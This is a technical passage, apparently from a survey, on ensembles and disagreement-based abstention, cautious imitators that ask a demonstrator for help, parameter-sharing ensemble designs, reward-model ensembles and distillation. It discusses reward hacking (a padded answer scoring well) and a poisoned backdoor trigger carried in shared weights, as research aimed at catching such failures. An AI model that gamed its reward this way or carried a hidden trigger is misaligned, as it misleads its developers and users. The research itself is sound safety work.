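where I is the identity matrix. The first term is noise, and the second is the disagreement among all the members. The developer inverts one matrix after training and then needs only a few multiplications per input.

In the geography example, suppose there is almost no noise and τ² is 1. The variance for "area of Ohio" falls from 3 before training to 0, as unanimity requires. For "population of Ohio" it falls only to about 1.6, because the program has learned something about "of" and "Ohio" but nothing about "population".

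The formula uses the training inputs but not the training outputs, so if someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the variance shrinks as the data grow even though the line stays wrong. A small variance is evidence of an accurate prediction only if the true relationship is linear.

### An imitator that asks when models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a similar idea to actions. Their learner imitates a person, the demonstrator, in an environment that never resets, so it can't afford to learn from a disastrous mistake. At each step, it does the following:

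1. Weight every candidate model of the demonstrator by its prior probability and by how well it predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
2. Keep the leading models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it.
4. Act according to these lowest probabilities, and use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

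As an invented example, suppose three leading models predict what an office assistant would do with a file.

| | Send it | Keep it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator asks for help with the remaining 20%. It never deletes the file by itself, because two of the models predict that the demonstrator never would. By comparison, consensus sampling can accept an output to which some models assign a low probability, though less often.

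If the true model is among the leading ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The true model always stays among them with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more models among the leading ones, so the imitator asks more questions.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. She decides on four yes-or-no features for each client, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and says yes to each with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. That gives 3¹², or about 530,000, possible models of her. The features are independent, so 36 numbers determine the weights of all the models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator consulted her about 487 times on average, and no client left.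 Clients wanted a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the imitator consulted her on roughly 4% of requests.

The general proof is much weaker than this result. It shows that questions become rarer over time, but its upper bound on the sum of their cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events the demonstrator would almost never cause remain unlikely under the imitator. That bound improves only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so it gives no useful limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster for the travel agent.

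A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the authors' post about the paper, argued that some of this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose many wrong models match the demonstrator perfectly, except that each predicts a wrong action on a different day. The imitator can't tell in advance which prediction to ignore, so it has to ask the demonstrator every day, and the number of questions grows as 1/w. For a realistic model of a person, w could be astronomically small.

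One of the paper's authors replied that most wrong models would fail early and together, so a few questions would eliminate a large share of them. In this view, the difficulty depends on the ratio between the weight of the models that fail only later, through a harmful action, and the weight of the true model. Another commenter sketched an algorithm for a simplified case in which the number of questions is roughly proportional to that ratio. If the ratio is 1,000, the demonstrator could probably answer that many questions. If describing the true model takes 100 more bits than describing a harmful one, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰, which is far too many questions for the scheme to work. The participants did not settle which ratio is more realistic.

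They also noted that an efficient learner would probably run one good model most of the time, whereas this one has to run every leading model at every step. The travel agent's simple structure avoids most of that computation, but a model of a real person would have no such structure.

### Extensions since 2024

Later papers apply the same caution to other decisions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the probability that an action causes harm by using the most pessimistic theory of the world that remains plausible. The bound divides each theory's weight by δw, where w is again the prior weight of the truth and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, a theory that predicts that harm is certain can raise the bound to 100% even if its weight is only one in 100 million. A developer who blocked actions on this basis might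 block nearly every action.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator in reinforcement learning. Developers often use a KL divergence penalty to keep a model close to a base model that imitates people. An ordinary Bayesian imitator may give some probability to actions that no person would take, because it is unsure. The cautious imitator gives these actions less probability, and the paper proves that, for a small enough α, a penalty based on it is at least as strict as one based on the trusted person's real behaviour.

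In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell do without Bayesian inference, which often takes too much computation in complex environments. Their agent can ask a mentor for help, and they assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that even then, an agent in general either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both approach zero over time. For some families, the inputs must also be somewhat random, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who picks each input exactly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach to environments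 that the agent's actions change permanently.

### When every consistent model is wrong

All these guarantees require the model family to contain the truth, or at least the mentor's policy. In GeoQuery, "largest" means biggest in "largest city" but longest in "largest river". If a program that treats each word separately has learned "largest city", "city" and "river", it can compute "largest river" as "largest city" − "city" + "river", and every consistent model will output a query for the biggest river instead of the longest. Khani and colleagues avoided this error by using pairs of neighbouring words, but they had to know about the problem first. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, for many real demonstrators, no computer model will be exactly right.

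Wrong labels can also exclude the true model. If developers know that the training outputs contain at most n wrong predicates, they can keep every model that misses by no more than n in total. In the whole-number version, the guarantee still holds, but the system abstains more often. In the version with fractions, a table entry can change slightly without exceeding the allowance, so the models never agree exactly. For classifiers, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) showed that a learner with noisy labels or an imperfect model family can still match the best model in that family on the inputs it answers. That model may still make mistakes, and the exact method is too hard to compute, so the paper used an approximation.

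Agreement among a few language models or samples is weaker evidence than agreement among all consistent models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), unanimous answers from four models were right 99.5% of the time on a set of maths problems, but only 77% of the time on graduate science questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied medical question-answering systems that sometimes give the same wrong answer in every sample. With an added check on how the system reached its consensus, it could answer six in ten of the unanimous questions, and 9% of those answers were still wrong.

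Neural networks make the strict rule nearly useless. A large network can usually fit even random labels, so some network will fit the training data plus either label for a new input, and the classifier would always abstain. To answer anything, developers have to treat some of the fitting networks as more plausible than others, and nobody knows a tractable way to describe all those networks and how plausible each one is. The shortcut of checking two models also fails, because it relies on the average of any two models that fit the data also fitting the data. That is true of linear models, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a network that doesn't fit.

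## Approximate ensembles inside one neural network

Exact unanimity is infeasible for neural networks, but developers can approximate it with a few members that share most of their parameters. The several ways to do this differ in whether they reduce training, memory or inference requirements.

The running example is a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a common size in language models. It has about 16.8 million weights. Four separately trained copies have 67.1 million, 300% more than one copy, and need four times the computation in both training and inference.

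### Dropout kept on at inference

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times with different units missing, and average the answers. Each pattern of missing units is a slightly different network. A layer of 4,096 units has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible patterns, so a single set of weights represents a very large ensemble.

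Training compute and memory use are about the same as for one network, but every sampled pattern needs its own pass at inference. The extra passes don't always improve predictions. In *BatchEnsemble*, Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) found that 16 passes through a translation Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, gave no better predictions than a single ordinary pass.

### BatchEnsemble

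Wen and colleagues proposed a different design, in which all members share one weight matrix W and each member i adds two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's own weights are

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, which means that a member can only rescale whole rows and columns of W. The computer never has to build Wᵢ. For each member, it does the following:

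1. Multiply the input, entry by entry, by rᵢ.
2. Multiply the result by the shared matrix W.
3. Multiply the output, entry by entry, by sᵢ.

In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each member adds 8,192 numbers. Four members add 32,768, or about 0.2% of the layer's weights.

The arithmetic at inference hardly shrinks, because step 2 starts from a different input for each member and the chip has to do all 16.8 million multiplications four times. But it can fetch W from memory once and use it for all four members. Four members may therefore run almost as fast as one if the chip spends most of its time loading weights, but they take about four times as long if it is already busy with arithmetic.

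This may be why the published speeds disagree. Wen and colleagues report that a BatchEnsemble with four members runs three times faster than four separate networks. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports 2.55 milliseconds per image for BatchEnsemble, 2.54 for four separate networks and 0.63 for one network.

Training time depends on how much data each member sees. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) showed every training image to all four members. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for four separate networks and 15 for one. Wen and colleagues instead divided the images among the members and trained for 50% longer than for a single network, so each member saw about three eighths as many examples as a single network would.

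On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3%, while separate networks reached 81.0%. The gain in translation was much smaller. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 for English to German, and the standard score for translation quality did not improve.

### Several inputs through one network

Havasi and colleagues wanted to save inference as well. They reasoned that developers can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without making it less accurate, so one network should have room for three or four smaller ones. Their design, called MIMO (multi-input, multi-output), changes only the first and last layers:

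1. In training, join three randomly chosen images into one input.
2. Give the network three outputs, and train each to classify its own image.
3. At inference, feed in three copies of the same image and average the three outputs.

The other two images contain no information about an output's own label, so each output learns to ignore them. To check this, Havasi and colleagues varied one image at a time and found that almost every unit in the network responded to only one of the three.

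MIMO adds 0.03% to the network's parameters and almost nothing to its running time. It saves little in training, because Havasi and colleagues repeated each example several times and trained for longer, which brought the cost close to that of a full ensemble. Their results on CIFAR-100 were as follows:

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 51.4% | 0.63 ms |
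| Three outputs, one shared input | 79.5% | 52.1% | 0.64 ms |
| MIMO, three members | 82.0% | 53.7% | 0.64 ms |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 81.5% | 54.1% | 2.55 ms |
| Four separate half-width networks | 81.5% | 53.7% | 0.82 ms |
| Four separate full-width networks | 82.7% | 54.1% | 2.54 ms |

Halving a layer's inputs and outputs leaves a quarter of its weights, so four half-width networks need about as much arithmetic as one full-width network. The half-width networks came within half a point of MIMO without sharing any weights.

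The network's capacity also limits how many members MIMO can have. Accuracy peaked with two to four members, because each additional member leaves less of the network for the others. A standard network for ImageNet could not fit even two independent members. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time, which let the members share features, and accuracy reached 77.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. A developer can raise this percentage to make the members more capable, but this also makes them less independent, and at 100% they would be almost identical.

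### Heads and adapters on a shared base

A simpler design runs the input through one base network and attaches several small output layers, called heads. Training and running it takes little more compute or memory than a single model. In *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 heads to a language model with two billion parameters, which added only 550,000 parameters, or 0.03%.

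The drawback is that all the heads work from the same features. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, heads on a shared base gave nearly identical predictions for every test image. A network that split into separate branches earlier, before its last group of layers, had more varied members and reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but took 50% longer to run.

Lee, Williams and colleagues instead add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head. During training, each head learns to cancel its random part and give the right answer on the training data. It isn't trained to do this on unfamiliar inputs, so the heads' outputs diverge there. Their disagreement can therefore indicate that an input is unlike the training data. But because it comes from random numbers rather than a second way of solving the problem, there is no particular reason to expect one head to be right when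 the others are wrong.

Low-rank adapters fall between separate heads and separate models. Each member keeps the base model's matrix W and adds its own LoRA update. At rank 8, an update to the 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 65,536 parameters, so four members add about 1.6% to the layer's parameter count. Each member needs its own fine-tuning run and its own pass at inference, because the members' internal values differ from the first adapted layer onwards. All members inherit the base model's errors from its original training, like the reward models that shared a starting model in the Google study.

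### Averaged weights

Weight averaging, described earlier as a remedy for forgetting, can also turn several ensemble members into one model. Let f(θ) be a model's output on some input, let θ₁ to θₘ be the parameters of the m members, and let θ̄ be their average. If the members are close together, then

f(θᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · (θᵢ − θ̄)

where ∇f(θ̄) lists how much the output changes with each parameter. The differences θᵢ − θ̄ add up to zero, so when we average this expression over all the members, the second term vanishes. The average of their outputs is then approximately f(θ̄), the output of the single averaged model.

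The approximation fails when the members are far apart, which is why they normally start from the same pretrained model. The only extra computation is for fine-tuning the members. However, the finished model gives only one answer, so it can't abstain when the members would have disagreed.

### Why sharing threatens independence

The table gives approximate costs for four members relative to one model, with the memory column based on the 4,096 by 4,096 layer.

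| Design | Training | Memory for weights | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 4× | 4× | 4 passes |
| Dropout kept on | 1× | 1× | 4 passes |
| BatchEnsemble | Up to 4× | 1.002× | 4 passes, with W fetched once |
| MIMO | About 4× | Just over 1× | 1 pass |
| Heads on a shared base | Just over 1× | Just over 1× | Just over 1 pass |
| Rank-8 adapters | 4 fine-tuning runs | 1.016× | 4 passes |
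| Averaged weights | 4 fine-tuning runs | 1× | 1 pass |

A weight that four members share is stored once, and a single training update changes it for all of them. The members also share any mistake the weight encodes, so a vote among them can't remove failures that come from it. For example, if an attacker poisons the training data and the hidden trigger ends up in the shared weights W, every BatchEnsemble member contains it. Training can also make the members more alike over time, because each update to the shared weights combines the changes that reduce each member's error.

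### Cheap ensembles of reward models

Ensembles of reward models are meant to make reward hacking harder. Reward models are an obvious place to use these designs because an ensemble of five separate models needs five passes for every answer the language model generates during training.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes three rules, proposed by Coste and colleagues, for combining the scores of several reward models. A developer can take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean minus a penalty of λ times the variance of the scores. The paper tries values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5.

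In an invented example, five reward models score a plain answer 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7, and a padded answer 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1.

| Rule | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 5.96 | 6.4 |

Under the lowest-score rule, one model's low score is enough to keep the padded answer from winning. The padded answer still wins if the developer uses the mean or sets λ too low. If the fifth model also gave it a 9, it would win under every rule.

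Multi-head reward models apply the lowest-score rule with much less compute. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes one that trains several heads in a second phase, after ordinary reward-model training. The spread of their scores indicates how confident the model is, and the lowest score tempers the main reward during reinforcement learning. This rule helps only if at least one head gives a flawed response a low score, which is doubtful when all the heads use the same features.

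Lee, Williams and colleagues tested whether there is a better way to use the heads than averaging them. On four tasks where the training data left the desired behaviour unclear, the best single head beat the average of all the heads. Nobody knows in advance which head will be best, so their method tests each head on a few labelled examples from the new setting and gives it a weight proportional to exp(−L), where L is the head's total error on those examples. With five labelled comparisons per setting, the reweighted ensemble was more accurate than the previous best reward model of its size across 18 test sets.

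The result shows that the heads had learned usefully different things. But it measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, not on those a language model produces while training against the ensemble, so it is only weak evidence of how much reward hacking the ensemble would prevent.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, average the weights of several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting model with different settings. The resulting single model scores each answer in one pass. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, in a setting where RLHF amplifies an unwanted bias in a language model's answers. During reinforcement learning, the share of biased answers rose with all three, but much faster with WARM than with the other two. When the reward models instead picked the best of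 several answers, they chose biased answers more often as the number of answers grew, at almost the same rate for all three.

Averaging failed because all three reward models scored biased answers above unbiased ones, so their average did too. Averaging is better suited to errors that differ between members, but this experiment did not isolate those errors. The ensembles in the Google study failed in a similar way, although their members did not share weights.

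### Whether the members really differ

A good ensemble score doesn't prove that the members disagree in useful ways, so researchers also measure disagreement directly. A common measure uses entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of one answer and highest when it gives all answers the same probability. The disagreement among members is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

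where H is entropy. Suppose two members answer a yes-or-no question. If both give each answer 50%, the disagreement is zero, because they are unsure in the same way. If one is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Zamyatin and colleagues used this measure on networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with four members or four dropout passes. They also tested the networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, using a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images. The last column shows how many of the house numbers were accepted.

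| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement on house numbers | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | – | – | 31.8% |
| Dropout kept on | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.122 | 32.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.010 | 29.7% |
| Four separate networks | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.277 | 19.9% |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed even on the house numbers, and the ensemble was no more accurate than one network. Dropout produced more disagreement but did not reject more house numbers. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical answers.

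Zamyatin and colleagues point to the rank-one restriction as a possible cause. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weights by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-one matrix. Two separately trained networks would almost never satisfy this condition, so BatchEnsemble can represent only a tiny fraction of the ensembles that separate training can produce.

These results conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who used wider networks and trained them for longer. They also found that disagreement was comparable to that of separate networks when training data was scarce. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier gain came from the larger networks rather than the ensemble.

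*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion on tabular and time-series data. Ten BatchEnsemble members predicted outcomes and estimated uncertainty about as well as ten separate networks. In one test, using California house prices, the researchers moved the most extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test set. The typical error of both ensembles rose to about 0.18, while a single network's rose to 0.54. Disagreement among the BatchEnsemble members (measured here as variance) rose from 0.001 to 0.073, so they were clearly not all the same model. Disagreement among the separate networks rose to 0.386.

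Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble has trouble with image networks because these already reuse the same weights across the whole picture. They acknowledge that this does not explain the results on handwritten digits, which came from an ordinary network without such reuse. The members' starting values may also play a part. Wen and colleagues proposed setting the entries of rᵢ and sᵢ to +1 or −1 at random, which gives two members opposite signs on about half their weights. Blørstad and colleagues found no benefit in a more elaborate alternative. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a bell curve centred on 1, so their members started out more alike. Neither study isolates the effect of this difference.

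An ensemble can also perform well when its members disagree little. On shifted census data, BatchEnsemble had the best uncertainty scores of all the methods that Blørstad and colleagues compared, although its members disagreed much less than the separate networks did. Some of its benefit may come from the way it trains the shared weights. That would help someone who wants good average predictions, but not a system that abstains when its members disagree.

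### Whether a larger model would do as well

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether even separately trained ensembles offer anything that a larger single network can't. They compared ensembles with 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet.

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals little about whether an image is unfamiliar beyond what each member's own uncertainty already shows. Members disagree more on unfamiliar images overall, but each member is also less certain about those images on its own. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same. Many researchers had assumed that ensembles recognise unfamiliar images because their members disagree more about them.

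Abe and colleagues also measured how much the prediction for each image improved with an ensemble of small networks and with a single wider network of similar accuracy. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10, so the ensemble and the wider network mostly helped with the same images. On altered or newly collected images, ensembles did no better than expected of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images. They report the same conclusions for dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

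A developer with a fixed budget who wants accurate and well-calibrated predictions may therefore do just as well with one larger network. The argument is weaker for rare failures, because these experiments measure performance across whole test sets of images. Consensus sampling could catch a backdoor with several separately trained models, but a larger network comes from one training run and has no other members to expose it. In most of the designs above, the members also come from one training run, so these designs lose much of this advantage.

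### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Scaling up can make disagreement harder to interpret. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) starts with a simple case in which a developer trains many networks, divides them into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the groups disagree. As the groups get larger, their averages converge and the disagreement shrinks toward zero. For example, if single networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

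The groups may all be converging on a wrong answer. The networks' total disagreement is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them, and someone who sees only the group averages can't detect the disagreement that remains within groups. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and found that larger groups disagreed less about unfamiliar images and were somewhat worse at recognising them.

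Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble of this kind. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members, so the outputs of several wide networks would agree even if their internal parts differ. To test whether disagreement falls with width, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 128 times wider. Accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.5%. Average disagreement fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits, and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing, which the networks were not trained on.

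The ensembles still told clothing from digits about as well as before. The chance that a random picture of clothing caused more disagreement than a random digit rose slightly, from 82% to 85%. But disagreement had become smaller everywhere, so a developer who has set a system to abstain above a fixed level of disagreement would have to choose that level again after making the networks larger. Otherwise, the system would answer more of the unfamiliar inputs.

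Kirsch did not run such a test on language models. The earlier finding that more accurate language models agree more often on wrong answers fits the same pattern, but those models differed in many ways besides size, and shared training data could also explain their agreement.

If the disagreement is hidden inside a wide network, it should be possible to get some of it back. Kirsch tried this with one of the networks that had been widened 64 times:

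1. Keep the trained weights fixed.
2. For each of ten sub-models, choose which rows and columns of each weight matrix to keep.
3. Adjust these choices so that each sub-model still classifies the training digits well but uses different parts of the network from the others.

The ten sub-models disagreed by 0.086 on clothing, compared with 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the same width, so a single training run produced most of the disagreement that separate training did. But the sub-models' combined uncertainty was no better at separating clothing from digits than the uncertainty of the original wide network, scoring 83.8% compared with 84.3%.

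Kirsch also extracted members from large pretrained image classifiers without further training. These networks normally average over all regions of a picture before classifying it. He removed the averaging so that each region gave its own prediction, with up to 49 regions in one type of network. Disagreement among the regions helped identify which pictures the network was likely to get wrong, but the advantage over the original network depended on the architecture, the measure of uncertainty and whether he had first recalibrated the network's confidence. He called the results "mixed but promising" and noted that they don't prove averaging inside the network causes the collapse.

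## Distilling a slow, reliable system into a fast one

Kirsch looked for an ensemble inside a network he had already trained. Distillation instead starts with a slow teacher and trains a fast student to copy it. The teacher can be an ensemble, a model that writes many drafts and keeps the best one, or a text generator with a filter like Redwood's.

### The procedure and the loss

Distillation has four steps:

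1. Choose a large set of inputs. They don't need correct answers, because the teacher will supply its own.
2. Run the teacher on every input and store its outputs.
3. Train the student to reproduce those outputs.
4. Deploy only the student.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual loss, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. A classifier computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class i, and turns the logits into probabilities:

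qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Networks normally use T = 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Here is the effect on a picture of a car, with invented logits:

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 99.7% | 70% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9% |

The correct label, "car", contains no information about the other two classes. The teacher's probabilities show that this car looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, and such comparisons help the student generalise as the teacher does. At a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities for the other two classes are so small that they hardly affect training, but at T = 5 they are large enough to make a difference.

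The student's loss is

(1 − w) · T² · C(p, q) + w · C(y, q₁)

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and y is the correct label. C is the cross-entropy, C(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is lowest when q equals p. The factor T² makes up for the softening, which shrinks the gradients by about that much. The second term needs correct labels, so developers leave it out for unlabelled inputs. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small w. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

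The temperature also determines how much the student learns about outputs to which the teacher gives almost no probability. At a very high temperature, the loss amounts to matching every logit, including the very low ones. At a lower temperature, the very low logits have little effect on the loss. This can help, since they may be noisy and a small student can't copy everything. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while for students with 300 or more units, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. A developer who wants reliability has more reason to care about the low logits, because failures should have low logits.

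In the main digit experiment, a large network got 67 of 10,000 test digits wrong. A smaller network got 146 wrong when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The large network was trained with dropout, which made it an implicit ensemble.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training inputs. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they raised the one parameter that sets the student's general tendency to answer "3", it misread only 14. It had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on other digits. The result is encouraging for inputs that a developer forgets to include, but Hinton and colleagues used the test results to choose the correction, and a developer who doesn't know what is missing can't do that.

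### Copying the teacher's text or grading the student's

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so a developer can apply the same loss to every token. If the teacher doesn't provide usable probabilities, for example because it is a procedure that writes drafts and chooses among them, the student can train on the teacher's text instead.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores it, for instance by calculating the probability it would have given each token. This trains the student on the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it trained only on the teacher's text, one odd sentence could put it in a situation unlike any it had seen in training. However, the teacher has to run on new text throughout training, so the developer can't store its outputs once and reuse them.

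The two methods also penalise different errors. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the two directions of the KL divergence. Copying minimises KL(teacher‖student), which is large when the student fails to write things the teacher would. Grading minimises KL(student‖teacher), which is large when the student writes things the teacher would not. Copying can make the student spread its probability over too many answers, and grading can make it concentrate on a few, so *BOND* minimises a weighted average of the two divergences.

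Grading seems better for preventing failures, since that mostly means not writing what the teacher would not write, but its advantage is small when failures are rare. Suppose the teacher gives a disastrous answer once in a million times and the student gives it once in 10,000 times. The difference adds only about 0.0001 to the first divergence and 0.0004 to the second. The teacher would also see, on average, only one such answer in every 10,000 the student writes. On-policy distillation can therefore correct mistakes that the student makes fairly often, but for rarer ones the developer still has to search for inputs that provoke them.

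### The break-even point

Distillation requires extra computation in advance and saves some at every later query. As an illustration, take an ensemble of eight members and a student as large as one of them, and count the cost in runs of a single model. Running the ensemble on N training examples takes 8N runs. Training on an example takes about as much computation as three runs, the figure that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, so one pass through the examples adds 3N. Each later query takes one run instead of eight and saves seven. The developer recovers the cost after

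(8N + 3N) / 7 ≈ 1.6N

queries. With a million training examples, that is about 1.6 million queries. For k members and e passes through the stored outputs, the break-even point is (k + 3e)N / (k − 1).

| Members | One training pass | Ten training passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5N | 32N |
| 8 | 1.6N | 5.4N |
| 100 | 1.04N | 1.3N |

Distillation is thus most worthwhile when the teacher is very slow. The calculation assumes that training examples and queries are equally long. It leaves out the compute for training the ensemble, which the developer needs with or without distillation. Training an ensemble can itself take too long. Hinton and colleagues mention a Google image classifier that took about six months to train, and they could not wait several years for an ensemble of such models.

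It also leaves out the cost of testing. The student is a new model, so a failure-free test of the ensemble doesn't show that the student is reliable, and the developer has to pay for the long test again.

A student probably needs a large N to be reliable on rare inputs. A random sample must contain several million inputs to include a few examples of a situation that arises once in a million queries. With N at three million, the break-even point is still only 4.7 million queries, which a popular product can receive within minutes or hours. For such a product, whether the student is as reliable as the teacher matters much more than the computation.

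### Ensembles compressed into one model

Hinton and colleagues also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one student. Each of the ten had about 85 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 hours of spoken English, and they differed only in their random starting values. One model alone identified the right speech sound in 58.9% of short slices of audio, the ensemble in 61.1%, and the student in 60.8%. The student therefore kept more than 80% of the ensemble's advantage while using a tenth of the computation at inference. The share of wrong words, which is what users notice, improved less, from 10.9% for one model to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student.

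Kim, Kotha and colleagues did something similar with language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). To study how to train a model when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models on this text, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged their logits. They then generated new text from the ensemble without a prompt and trained a new student from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original.

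| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model of this size | 3.57 | 35.5 | 1× |
| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 | 27.7 | 8× |
| Student | 3.36 | 28.8 | 1× |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. It also did better than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues predict for a single model of unlimited size trained on the same text. On three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, it beat a conventionally trained model of the same size by about 7% on average.

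Kim and colleagues also found that a student distilled from a single model of the same size and design could outperform that model, provided that the student trained on both the generated and the original text. They cite a theoretical explanation by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the student combines the features its teacher happened to learn with others that the student learns independently. If that explanation is right, this kind of distillation produces an implicit ensemble of two models.

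Both studies measured average quality, so neither can show whether the students are as reliable as the ensembles. The hundredfold increase in ruinous answers described above would change a loss by at most about 0.0001, and the table gives losses to only two decimal places.

### When ordinary training works better

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared distillation with ordinary training more systematically. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, its amount of training data and the teacher's loss, usually to within about 1%.

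"Distillation Scaling Laws" concludes that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. First, the student's training data and computation must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as teaching several students. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, using the same total computation for ordinary training always gives a better model.

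This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, who had a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. Busbridge and colleagues mostly studied the more usual case, in which a developer who skips distillation can use the computation to train on more text.

Lowering a teacher's loss improves the student only up to a point, after which the student's loss starts to rise. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and explain it by the student's limited ability to learn, which depends on its training as well as its size. They found that the teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small student may therefore learn more from a simpler teacher than from an excellent but very complicated one.

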